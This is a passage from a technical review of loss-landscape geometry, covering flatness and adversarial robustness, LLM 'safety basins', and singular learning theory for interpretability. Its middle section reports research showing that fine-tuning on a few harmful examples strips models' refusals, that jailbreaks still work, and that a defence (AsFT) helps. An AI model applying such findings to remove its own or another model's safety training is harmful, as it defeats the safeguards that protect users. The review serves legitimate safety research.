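The loss surface over weights and the loss surface over inputs must be at least partly related, because sharpness is linked to input sensitivity, as the previous section described. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) proves that SGD's tendency to keep weight gradients small also limits the expected curvature around inputs. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument for language models.

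Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, conclude that flatness gives resistance only close to an input. Adversarial examples often lie in large flat regions where the network assigns high confidence to the wrong class. The classifier with $w=1{,}000$ has such a region at $x=-0.1$, where its loss is 100 but the curvature is practically zero. They argue that to resist larger changes, the loss has to curve sharply away from the data.

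Even the guarantee for small changes is flawed, as Opazo (2026) points out in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*. Its formula leaves out the slope of the loss because the slope is supposed to be zero at a minimum, but only the average slope over the training data has to be zero there. Opazo's counterexample has three copies of the input 1, two with the label 1 and one with the label 0. The best model gives label 1 a probability of two-thirds. The slopes for the three examples cancel, but none is zero. Changing the input to 0.99 raises the loss on a copy with label 1 by 0.0023, more than 210 times what the formula allows.

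Leaving out the slope matters in trained networks too. Opazo changed the final-layer features of five ResNets on 2,048 test images. For changes of up to 0.3% of the features' size, the loss rose by more than the limit based on curvature alone in every case. Opazo also gives a corrected limit that includes the slope, but it applies to changes in the features. A guarantee about images also needs a proven limit on how much a change to the image can alter the features.

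Another weakness of the formula's flatness measure is that adding the same numbers to every class's final-layer weights can make the measure arbitrarily large without changing any predictions. Ting Han and colleagues used the same measure in the grokking experiment described in the previous section, so their intervention may have changed more than the flatness of the learned function.

### Cause or correlation?

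CURE provides the best causal evidence about the input surface. Penalising curvature raised accuracy under attack from zero to 36%, and robustness improved as curvature fell during fine-tuning. But the penalty may also have changed the slope and the distance to the threshold, both of which affect resistance in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' formula. Isolating the effect of curvature would require comparing networks that match on both. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) instead changes the function that each unit applies to its input. Functions with low curvature largely prevented overfitting in adversarial training. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) continues this work.

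*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) still describes flatness of the weight surface as strongly correlated with robust generalisation. AWP provides more than a correlation, because it changes the training and improves robustness. But when its developers tried very large random weight perturbations, accuracy on attacked test images fell, even though the plotted surface was about as flat as with AWP. The networks could no longer fit the adversarial training images well. Making AWP's own perturbations too large produced the flattest surface but lowered robustness.

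*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) confirmed that large perturbations do harm and attributed AWP's gains mainly to less overfitting. Perturbing the weights therefore causes an improvement, but the experiments don't establish that flatness is the reason. Flatness also isn't necessary for every kind of robustness. Mason-Williams and colleagues' sharper networks performed better on corrupted images, although those corruptions weren't designed to fool the networks.

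## What do the landscapes of large language models look like?

Plots of large language models' landscapes often show a test score, such as the percentage of harmful requests a model answers, instead of the loss. A score can stay the same while the loss changes, which explains part of the disagreement about what these landscapes look like.

### Safety basins

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, studied four open models with seven or eight billion parameters: LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna. All four were aligned, which here means trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For each model, the researchers did the following:

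1. Draw a random direction and normalise it, layer by layer instead of filter by filter.
2. Move the weights along it in 20 steps, up to half of each layer's norm either way.
3. At each step, give the model 80 harmful requests and count the replies that contain no refusal phrase.

Near each original model, the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered hardly changed. Further out, it jumped to almost 100%. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a safety basin.

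Counting refusal phrases is a crude test, because a broken model that produces gibberish doesn't refuse anything. But the basin also appeared when a separate model judged the replies, and with a second set of requests. The loss of refusals was not just a general breakdown, since LLaMA2's writing stayed fluent until the weights had moved by about 40% of their norm. After a 25% move in one direction, it answered a harmful request and solved a simple sum, while after a 25% move in the opposite direction, it refused the request but failed the sum.

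### The VISAGE score

To compare models, Peng and colleagues propose a score called VISAGE:

$$\mathrm{VISAGE}=\mathbb{E}\big[S_{\max}-S(\alpha)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad S(\alpha)<S_{\max}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a random position between −0.5 and 0.5 on the line, $S(\alpha)$ is the percentage of harmful requests the model answers at that position, and $S_{\max}$ is 100. The score is the average over three random directions, and a higher score means a safer neighbourhood.

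The condition on the right excludes every position where the model refuses nothing. Suppose one model refuses everything within 0.1 of the centre and nothing further out, while another does the same with a limit of 0.4. Both score 100, although the second basin is four times as wide. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave width to future work, but *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) treats VISAGE as a measure of the basin's volume.

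They then fine-tuned two of the models on small sets of harmful examples. These are the percentages of 520 harmful requests that each model answered:

| Model | VISAGE | Before | After 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | 85.3 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna | 73.3 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that VISAGE measures, in advance, how risky it is to fine-tune a model. The evidence is thin. With only two models, a score would rank them correctly by chance half the time, and both models lost nearly all their refusals after fine-tuning on ten examples. Another table in the paper lists a VISAGE of 77.4 for the same version of Vicuna with its default prompt.

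When the researchers mixed 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones, the percentages stayed at 0.2% for LLaMA2 and 1.3% for Vicuna. They say this training kept the models inside the basin, but the basin is defined as the region where a model stays safe, so the explanation mostly restates the result. The safe examples also trained the models to refuse, which could explain the result without reference to a landscape.

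The shape also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Here are some of the VISAGE scores:

| Model | Its own prompt | No prompt | Role-play prompt | LLaMA2's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | 85.3 | 80.7 | 86.6 | 85.3 |
| LLaMA3 | None | 81.1 | 78.4 | 90.4 |
| Mistral 0.1 | 74.1 | 20.8 | 52.7 | 85.7 |
| Mistral 0.2 | 82.0 | 64.9 | 75.5 | 73.7 |
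| Vicuna 1.3 | 82.0 | 56.1 | 77.1 | 80.2 |

Removing the prompt lowered Mistral 0.1's safety score by more than 50 points, even though its weights stayed the same. A safety landscape therefore describes a model together with its prompt. Peng and colleagues say that LLaMA2's prompt, which includes an instruction to answer safely, improves safety in every model, but in their table it lowers the scores of Mistral 0.2 and Vicuna 1.3.

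### Is the basin peculiar to safety?

Peng and colleagues also tested LLaMA2 on multiple-choice questions about algebra, American history and foreign policy. Along one random direction, they found that scores changed gradually, with no steep edge, and concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety. They describe ability as highest at the original weights, but in their detailed results the algebra score has a second, equal peak elsewhere, and the foreign policy score is slightly higher away from the original weights.

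Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) disagree. In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, an earlier version of the paper on basin-like landscapes mentioned in the previous section, they found basins for mathematics, coding and general ability as well as safety. In their account, pre-training creates a basin of basic ability, and fine-tuning creates smaller basins inside it for particular skills. Models perform almost identically anywhere within a basin and lose the corresponding ability outside it.

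They attribute the disagreement to scoring. A score based on the likelihood of an answer changes smoothly with the weights, while a score that only counts answers as right or wrong can stay flat and then drop. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and its internal score for the right one is ahead by 4. Moving the weights reduces that lead by 2 for every 0.1 of distance:

| Distance moved | Lead of the right answer | Probability of the right answer | Loss | Answer chosen |
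|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 0.02 | Right |
| 0.1 | 2 | 88% | 0.13 | Right |
| 0.15 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 | Right |
| 0.25 | −1 | 27% | 1.31 | Wrong |

The loss rises from the start, but the chosen answer changes only when its lead over the next-best answer reaches zero. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about unsafe replies. If a model always picks its top-scoring token, its output can change abruptly after a tiny change in the weights. If it samples from its probabilities instead, the expected rate of unsafe replies changes smoothly, though possibly very fast.

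Right-or-wrong scoring explains the flat floor better than the steep edge, because the average over a whole test would still fall gradually if different questions flipped at very different distances. Refusals may flip at similar distances because they depend on one shared tendency. Long answers could also sharpen the drop. If a solution has 200 steps and each has a 99.9% chance of being acceptable, the whole solution is acceptable 82% of the time, but at 99% per step this falls to 13%. A four-option test involves neither a shared tendency nor long answers, and guessing still earns 25%, so the score has less room to fall.

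The loss itself can also have steep edges. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) plotted the loss of LLaMA-3 8B before and after fine-tuning, along directions chosen using gradients. The loss rose sharply at similar distances in both versions. So the edges of a basin can't all be artefacts of scoring, although these directions weren't random.

### Larger models

Chen and colleagues compared models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that basins grow with model size. Peng and colleagues found the same growth from the 7-billion to the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2. Training settings may also affect the basins. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) describes a trade-off in which noisier training tends to find wide basins and less noisy training finds deeper ones, with lower loss.

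*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) complicates the picture of a flat floor. Gan and Isola made 1,000 copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models, again from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight in each copy, and tested the copies on reasoning tasks. The small models were near a local peak in accuracy, so most changes made them worse. Many copies of the larger models did better than the original, and the share that did so rose with model size. Changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others, so averaging over tasks could hide these differences.

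Some of the apparent improvements are probably luck. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search with 300 altered copies of each model, kept the 20 that did best on one set of school maths problems, and tested them on another set. At least one improvement held up in 12 of the 18 models, but on average only a fifth of the 20 copies still beat the original.

Gan and Isola also had the best altered copies vote on each answer, which raised accuracy substantially. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced these gains and then got similar ones without changing the weights. For each voter, they added a different fixed set of random numbers to the model's scores for possible next tokens, and they again kept the best voters. On a set of competition maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter model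 OLMo-3 scored 63.3% on its own, 74.7% with altered weights and 81.3% with altered token scores.

The gains from voting are therefore weak evidence about the landscape, since varied answers, selection and voting can produce them around a single point. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure nearby. Their analysis suggests that small weight changes mainly shift the token scores, so some of the improved copies may differ from the original more in how likely they are to produce certain words than in how well they reason. Gan and Isola likewise attribute part of their gains to better-formatted answers.

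### Most directions and the worst direction

Plots along random directions can miss a few very steep ones, so Chen and colleagues distinguish the most-case landscape, which is the loss along most directions, from the worst-case landscape, which is the loss along the most damaging direction.

For the most-case landscape, they make a statistical claim: with 99% confidence, more than 90% of directions form a basin for Qwen2.5-7B at a given noise scale. They use the Clopper–Pearson method, which works like this:

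1. Draw random directions independently and count how many show a basin.
2. For each possible true share $p$, compute the probability of a count at least that high.
3. Reject the values of $p$ for which that probability is below 1%. The lowest value left is the 99% lower limit.

If all $n$ sampled directions show a basin, the 99% lower confidence limit on the fraction of all directions that do is the $p$ for which $p^n=0.01$. Sampling 44 directions is enough to put this limit just above 90%, because $0.9^{44}$ is about 0.0097. If one sampled direction doesn't show a basin, 64 are needed. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so a small sample can support a claim about a space with billions of dimensions.

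The claim covers only one model, and it's unclear how wide the tested basin is because the paper gives the noise scale as 0.01, 0.003 and 0.03 in different places. It also allows for up to 10% of directions being bad. Even if 90% of random directions are good, that doesn't mean 90% of fine-tuning runs will be, because training follows gradients rather than random directions.

Chen and colleagues found that the landscape is consistently sharp along worst-case directions. Fine-tuning intended to do damage moves in nearly these directions, which explains how it can quickly destroy abilities that survive much larger random changes. The researchers argue that ordinary fine-tuning should preserve a model's earlier abilities if it stays inside the most-case basin. This is plausible if the direction of fine-tuning affects those abilities much as a random direction would, but a basin measured along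 random directions can't guarantee that they survive.

### A limit on lost performance

Chen and colleagues also derive a limit on how much performance any fine-tuning can destroy, including the harmful kind. The idea is to consider a cloud of noisy copies of the model instead of the model alone. Let $G(\theta)$ be the average score, between 0 and 1, of copies with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to each weight. If fine-tuning moves the centre of the cloud only a little compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so their average scores must be similar. The standard result for bell-curve noise is

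$$G(\theta')\ge\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(G(\theta))-\frac{\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve is below $z$. This holds whichever way the weights move, because the noise is the same in every direction.

The guarantee covers only very short distances. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.01 and the noisy copies score 0.9 on average. The guaranteed average is 0.61 after a move of 0.01 and 0.04 after a move of 0.03. But noise of this size typically moves a model with seven billion weights by about 840, because the small changes to individual weights add up. The random experiments therefore test distances tens of thousands of times larger than the guarantee covers. Making the basin ten times as wide would extend the guarantee only to about 0.3.

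Every fine-tuning distance that Chen and colleagues list is larger than the radius their limit guarantees. The limit is valid, but it doesn't explain why those models kept or lost their abilities. It also applies to the average performance of the noisy copies, so the fine-tuned model itself could do worse.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* derives a related limit by assuming that the unsafe rate can't change too fast as the weights move. The paper notes that this limit is "not a safety certificate" because it restricts improvement as much as deterioration, so a model that stays close to an unsafe starting point stays unsafe.

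### From weights to inputs

Chen and colleagues further argue that a large basin protects a model against changes to its input. As in the earlier argument about sharpness and input sensitivity, a change to a layer's input can imitate a change to its weights. If $W$ is the weight matrix, $x$ the input and $\delta$ the change to the input, then

$$W(x+\delta)=(W+\Delta)x,\qquad \Delta=\frac{W\delta\,x^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

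With a single weight of 2 and an input of 1, raising either the input to 1.1 or the weight to 2.2 gives the same output, 2.2. If the model tolerates the weight change $\Delta$, it should therefore tolerate the input change $\delta$ too.

Chen and colleagues call this argument heuristic, and it has a large gap. An attacker can choose a $\delta$ whose matching weight change $\Delta$ points in a steep direction, rather than a random one. The most-case basin gives no protection in such a direction, and the limit that covers every direction applies only to tiny moves. But text changes a whole token at a time. Replacing a word can change its input vector by as much as the vector's length, so $\Delta$ can be as large as the weights.

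The evidence from Peng and colleagues fits these doubts. LLaMA2 had a clear safety basin, but four of six known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) still worked on it. Some of these failed after small random changes to the weights, so the jailbreaks were apparently tuned to the exact weights. Six prompts are a very small sample, though, and the researchers note that attackers could design prompts against several altered copies of the model at once.

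### Using the basin in training

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to keep fine-tuning inside the basin. They define the alignment direction as a model's weights after alignment minus its weights before. They then measured how far they could move three models' weights before safety failed. In Llama-2, they could move the weights 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along a harmful fine-tuning direction. The ratio was 44 in Qwen-2 and 67 in Gemma-2. They call this shape a narrow safety basin.

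AsFT splits each weight update into a part along the alignment direction and a part at right angles to it, $\Delta_\perp$, and penalises the second part:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\lVert\Delta_\perp\rVert^2$$

The table gives the results of fine-tuning four models to sort news stories, when 10% of the 1,000 training examples were harmful:

| Model | Unsafe replies, ordinary fine-tuning | Unsafe replies, AsFT | Task accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Task accuracy, AsFT |
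|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 17.6% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 73.6% | 15.2% | 90.3% | 92.3% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 49.2% | 5.2% | 90.3% | 87.9% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 32.0% | 6.0% | 88.3% | 86.6% |

The method clearly reduced unsafe replies, though it slightly lowered accuracy for two of the models. The geometric explanation is less certain. Yang and colleagues say that moving at right angles to the alignment direction quickly destroys safety. But random directions are also almost exactly at right angles to it, and Peng and colleagues found that small random moves are safe. So the harmful direction must be special in some other way.

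For the same reason, penalising everything at right angles to one direction comes close to penalising all movement, so AsFT may work largely by keeping the model near its starting point. When Yang and colleagues instead penalised movement along the alignment direction, the model still gave many unsafe replies. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because blocking one direction leaves training almost completely free. Penalising the total size of the update would be a fairer comparison.

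A variant of AsFT gives better evidence that direction matters. It uses harmful examples to find harmful directions and steers training away from them, leaving more of the parameter space open. Averaged over five training-set sizes, it cut Llama-2's unsafe replies from 14.8% to 9.0%, with about the same task accuracy.

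## Can local geometry reveal how a model computes?

Changing a weight should raise the loss if the weight does something useful, and leave the loss unchanged otherwise. Several groups therefore measure how much a trained network's weights can change without raising the loss, hoping to learn which parts of the network do which jobs.

### Degeneracy

A solution is degenerate if many nearby parameter settings have nearly the same loss. Compare two losses that each depend on one weight, $w^2$ and $w^4$. Both have their minimum at $w=0$, but the range of weights that keeps the loss below a given threshold shrinks at different rates:

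| Loss threshold | Width of the range for $w^2$ | Width of the range for $w^4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

For a threshold $\epsilon$, the widths are $2\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $2\epsilon^{1/4}$. The exponent is the local learning coefficient, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same function. With more weights, the width becomes a volume,

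$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the coefficient and $c$ a constant. (Some landscapes add a slowly changing logarithmic factor.) If the loss rises like a parabola in all $d$ directions, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. A direction in which the loss never changes adds nothing, so a lower coefficient means a more degenerate solution. Lau and colleagues also treat $\lambda$ as a measure of complexity, because it is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the solution when you halve an already small error.

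The Hessian's eigenvalues at zero can't distinguish a loss of $w^4$ from a loss that doesn't depend on $w$. The second derivative is 0 for both, but their learning coefficients are 1/4 and 0. Conversely, $w^2$ and $100w^2$ have eigenvalues of 2 and 200 but the same learning coefficient, 1/2.

Lau and colleagues prove that the coefficient also stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of parameters. For the toy network with output $uvx$, it is therefore 1/2 everywhere on the valley floor, at $(10,0.1)$ as well as $(1,1)$, which avoids the rescaling problem that affects sharpness. But the coefficient is also 1/2 all along the valley floor of the toy loss $(u+v-1)^2$, where different solutions rely on different inputs, so it can't identify a mechanism on its own.

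### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a large network. Lau and colleagues instead draw parameter settings near the trained network $\theta^*$, with probabilities proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta L(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $\beta$ is $1/\ln n$, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the samples are pulled towards the trained network. The estimate is

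$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\text{average of }L(\theta)-L(\theta^*)\big)$$

A method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) produces the samples:

1. Start at the trained network.
2. Take a small downhill step, using a batch of training examples.
3. Move the weights slightly back towards the trained network.
4. Add a little random noise to every weight.
5. Repeat many times, discard the early settings and average the loss over the rest.

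Without a pull, the formula gives 1/2 for $w^2$ and 1/4 for $w^4$, whatever the value of $n\beta$. Adding a pull changes the estimate for $w^2$ to $n\beta/(2n\beta+\gamma)$. If $\gamma=2n\beta$, this is 1/4, the same as the estimate for $w^4$ without a pull. If the pull is too weak, the sampler can move to other solutions. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the aim as a region large enough to capture the minimum's volume but small enough to exclude its neighbours.

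The best evidence for the estimates comes from deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their inputs by weights. Mathematicians have worked out the true coefficients for these networks, and Lau and colleagues' estimates matched them closely in models with up to 100 million parameters. Lau and colleagues had no true values to check against for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, but higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower coefficients and higher test accuracy in that network. Ordinary flatness also tends to track accuracy when only settings like these vary, so this result doesn't show that the coefficient predicts accuracy better than flatness does.

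No one has proved that the sampling works in general. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that existing guarantees for SGLD require a limit on how fast the gradient grows away from a solution, and that even linear networks with two or more layers break this condition. They tested five samplers on networks with known coefficients. The most accurate sampler was a version of SGLD that adjusts each weight's step to the size of its recent gradients.

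Sampler settings can also cause outright failures. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), a badly chosen step size let the sampler drop into a different solution with a lower loss, so the researchers picked step sizes by hand. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) found that one fixed group of settings did not transfer to its network, where the estimate for the whole model was 157 ± 57. The estimate for one block of layers was much steadier, at 147 ± 2, but the estimate for a single inactive unit was negative, which is impossible for a true coefficient. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which samples in the same way to estimate a related quantity, tuned its settings separately for each of its two kinds of model.

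Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated coefficients for Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. They had no true values to check against, so they measured how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher coefficients were generally harder to compress. When they compressed a model by storing its weights less precisely, the relationship was nearly linear over much of training. This suggests the estimates rank saved copies of a large model sensibly, but compressibility doesn't show what the weights do.

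### Stages of training

Singular learning theory predicts that learning can happen in jumps. It concerns Bayesian inference, which spreads probability over all parameter settings and updates it as data arrive. With $n$ examples, most of the probability goes to the region with the lowest value of roughly

$$nL+\lambda\ln n$$

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 10, and another has a loss of 0.09 and a coefficient of 20. The first, simpler solution has the lower total until there are about 9,100 examples, after which the second, more accurate one does.

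Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so for real training this is only an analogy. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tested it on two small transformers. They estimated the coefficient throughout training, divided each run into stages wherever the curve levelled off, and then looked for changes in the model during each stage. Their language model had two layers and about three million parameters:

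| Training steps | Changes found |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learns which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Starts using position and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads begin to focus on the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict what followed it |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

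The second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, had to work out a linear rule from examples in its input. It first ignored the examples, then learned to use them. In the next two stages it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The coefficient fell over these stages, while many of the weights in a normalisation layer shrank to zero. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this shrinkage explains part of the fall, because the output had become insensitive to many parameters.

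Training from other random starts gave similar stages, so the stages weren't just an accident of one run. In the second transformer, Hessian statistics did not show the same clear boundaries. But the coefficient showed only when something was changing. To find out what was changing, the researchers needed measurements designed for each task, and they searched for changes after they had drawn the boundaries. With enough measurements to choose from, some change is likely to turn up in most stages.

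Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to interpret each change the method detects. They also leave establishing a causal link to future work, so "drives" in their title goes further than their evidence. The estimator also assumes the network is at a minimum, which is rarely true during training.

### Individual attention heads

A coefficient for the whole model can't show which part is changing. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) refined the coefficient in two ways, using the same kind of two-layer language model. They let only one attention head's weights vary, and they measured the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code.

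The heads' coefficients followed similar curves early in training and then separated. A clustering program grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the types of head that the researchers had identified by examining attention patterns and disabling heads. In the second layer, heads with low coefficients tended to follow simple rules, such as matching brackets, while heads with high coefficients had memorised more multigrams (common groups of tokens that needn't be adjacent).

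Two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a much higher coefficient on code. Wang and colleagues therefore expected that head to specialise in patterns common in code. They disabled each head in turn and checked which of the model's predictions worsened most. As expected, the head with the higher coefficient on code mattered more for repeated patterns involving punctuation and special characters.

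Wang and colleagues also used the method to find a new circuit, a group of components that work together on a task. They measured the loss on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple multigrams. Late in training, the coefficients on this text fell sharply for several first-layer heads, even though these heads still dealt mainly with multigrams. The researchers guessed that the heads had started to support second-layer heads instead. To test this, they blocked the signals from these heads to a second-layer head that matches brackets. By the end of training, blocking the signals raised the loss on nested brackets but had little effect on simple ones.

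The landscape helped the researchers decide where to look, while interventions inside the network showed what the heads were doing. The method also needed the whole training history, because the researchers could not confidently separate the groups using the final coefficients alone. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of their estimates more than the values. *Patterning* (2026) extends this work by combining the coefficient with measures that connect a model's training data to its internal structure.

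### A test against a known circuit

Ideally, researchers would identify a circuit without using the landscape, then check whether the landscape's geometry is consistent with it. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, did this for the language model Pythia-1B, on the task of choosing the right closing bracket in strings such as "( [ ] )". They divided the model into 144 components and used interventions to identify 26 that perform the task. When they removed information about which brackets were still open from the components that track it, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random information of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

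At this scale, the usual sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the pull, as in the $w^2$ example. Ji and colleagues therefore sampled only from a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same.

In the finished model, disabling components with higher estimated coefficients tended to have a larger effect, with a rank correlation of 0.64. Over 148 saved copies from training, changes in a component's total curvature had a typical correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of disabling it. Replacing that component's effect with the median effect across all components gave almost the same correlation, 0.50, so most of the agreement came from a trend across the whole model.

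At a setting where the coefficient estimate works as a count of the steeper directions, it was more specific to each component. Its correlation with changes in a component's effect was 0.47 for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for the 26 inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components grow stronger along directions that are already steep, so the count barely changes. A third measure, the curvature of the loss as one scales a component's output slightly up or down, had a correlation of 0.97. This scaling is a small version of disabling the component, so the agreement is less surprising.

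Assessing components one at a time also missed interactions between them. Disabling all eight first-layer heads together did far more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The sum of the heads' curvatures tracked that sum (0.71) but not the joint effect (0.03).

The results also weaken the practical case for going beyond curvature. Inside the safe region, the loss was so close to a parabola that higher-order terms typically changed the coefficient estimate by only 0.032% at one setting. The full list of curvatures therefore contained nearly all the information in the estimate, although the trace or the largest eigenvalue alone would not. The curvatures had no clear gap between large and small, so the estimate kept growing as Ji and colleagues gave the loss more weight in the sampling, and they could not report a single value as the coefficient.

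However, estimates from the sampler that strayed too far tracked how well the model had learned to represent the distance back to the last open bracket, with a correlation of 0.46, while the local measures missed this. The correlation of 0.64 in the finished model fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, although Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit for that kind of text.

### The loss kernel

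Sampling can also show which inputs a model treats alike. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, draw many low-loss settings near a trained network, compute the loss on each input at every setting, and measure how the losses on two inputs vary together:

$$K(z,z')=\mathrm{Cov}_\theta\big[\ell(\theta;z),\,\ell(\theta;z')\big]$$

For example, suppose that the toy model with output $ux_1+vx_2$ gives the right answers for the inputs $(1,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and that $u$ and $v$ vary independently. The losses on the first two inputs depend only on $u$, so they rise together and have a correlation of 1. The loss on the third depends only on $v$, so it has no correlation with the others.

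Adam and colleagues first tried this with 10,000 problems on a two-layer transformer that had learned both addition and division in clock arithmetic with 97 numbers. A map based on the correlations showed one cluster for addition, one for division, and a small one for divisions of zero, where the answer is always zero. The covariance between an addition problem and a division problem was usually close to zero, as the theory predicts for tasks that use separate weights.

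This was an easy test because the two tasks used different sets of input tokens. The weights that represent those tokens were already separate, which could account for some of the separation. Adam and colleagues also say that they don't understand the network well enough to confirm that it solves the tasks with separate mechanisms. And the clusters don't show how the network adds. It could use either of the two methods for clock arithmetic described earlier.

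They then applied the kernel to Inception-v1, an image classifier, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The map separated animals from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between. Dogs, primates, birds and insects formed their own regions among the animals. These groupings broadly matched WordNet, the hierarchical dictionary that supplies ImageNet's categories. Other close pairs, such as a fluffy coat and a fluffy animal, shared a colour, texture or layout. The map had no clear structure before training. During training, broad groups separated first and finer ones later.

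The kernel therefore recovered how the network groups images, but not which features or steps produce the grouping. The names of the groups came from WordNet. Adam and colleagues describe the kernel as a way to find related behaviours and suggest hypotheses, because it measures correlation, not causation. The results depend on the strength of the pull towards the trained network. The ImageNet calculation took three hours on four high-end graphics processors.

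### Curvature and memorised text

Curvature can also help distinguish memorisation from more general abilities. Earlier studies found that the loss around a memorised example is often sharply curved, since a small change can stop the model from recognising it. Curvature is less useful for judging single examples in image generators. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that curvature with respect to the input could show when a model as a whole had begun to memorise, but not how many copies of a particular image were in the training data.

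Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, noticed that averaging over many examples reverses the pattern seen in individual ones. Suppose the loss on each of 1,000 passages has a curvature of 100 along a private direction that affects no other passage, and a curvature of 1 along a direction that all the passages share. The average curvature is then 0.1 along each private direction and 1 along the shared one. Averaging therefore makes directions used for memorised text look flatter than directions that serve many inputs.

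They used this to edit language models, with an approximation to the curvature called K-FAC:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each weight matrix, record the signals going in and the gradients coming back.
2. Find the principal directions of the signals and of the gradients, and the strength of each.
3. Split the weight matrix into pieces, one for each pair of directions. Multiplying the two strengths gives the piece's approximate curvature.
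4. Keep the pieces with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, and delete the rest.

If the gradients have strengths 4 and 1 and the signals have strengths 3 and 1, the four pieces have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first makes up 60% of the total, so an edit that keeps 60% of the total curvature would delete the other three.

With that share, Merullo and colleagues edited three layers of OLMo-2 7B. They compared the result with Balanced Subnet, a method trained on examples of the text to be forgotten, and with a simpler edit that removes the weakest components of the weight matrices without measuring curvature. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better:

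| Edit | Training passages recited exactly | Historical quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Weakest components | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

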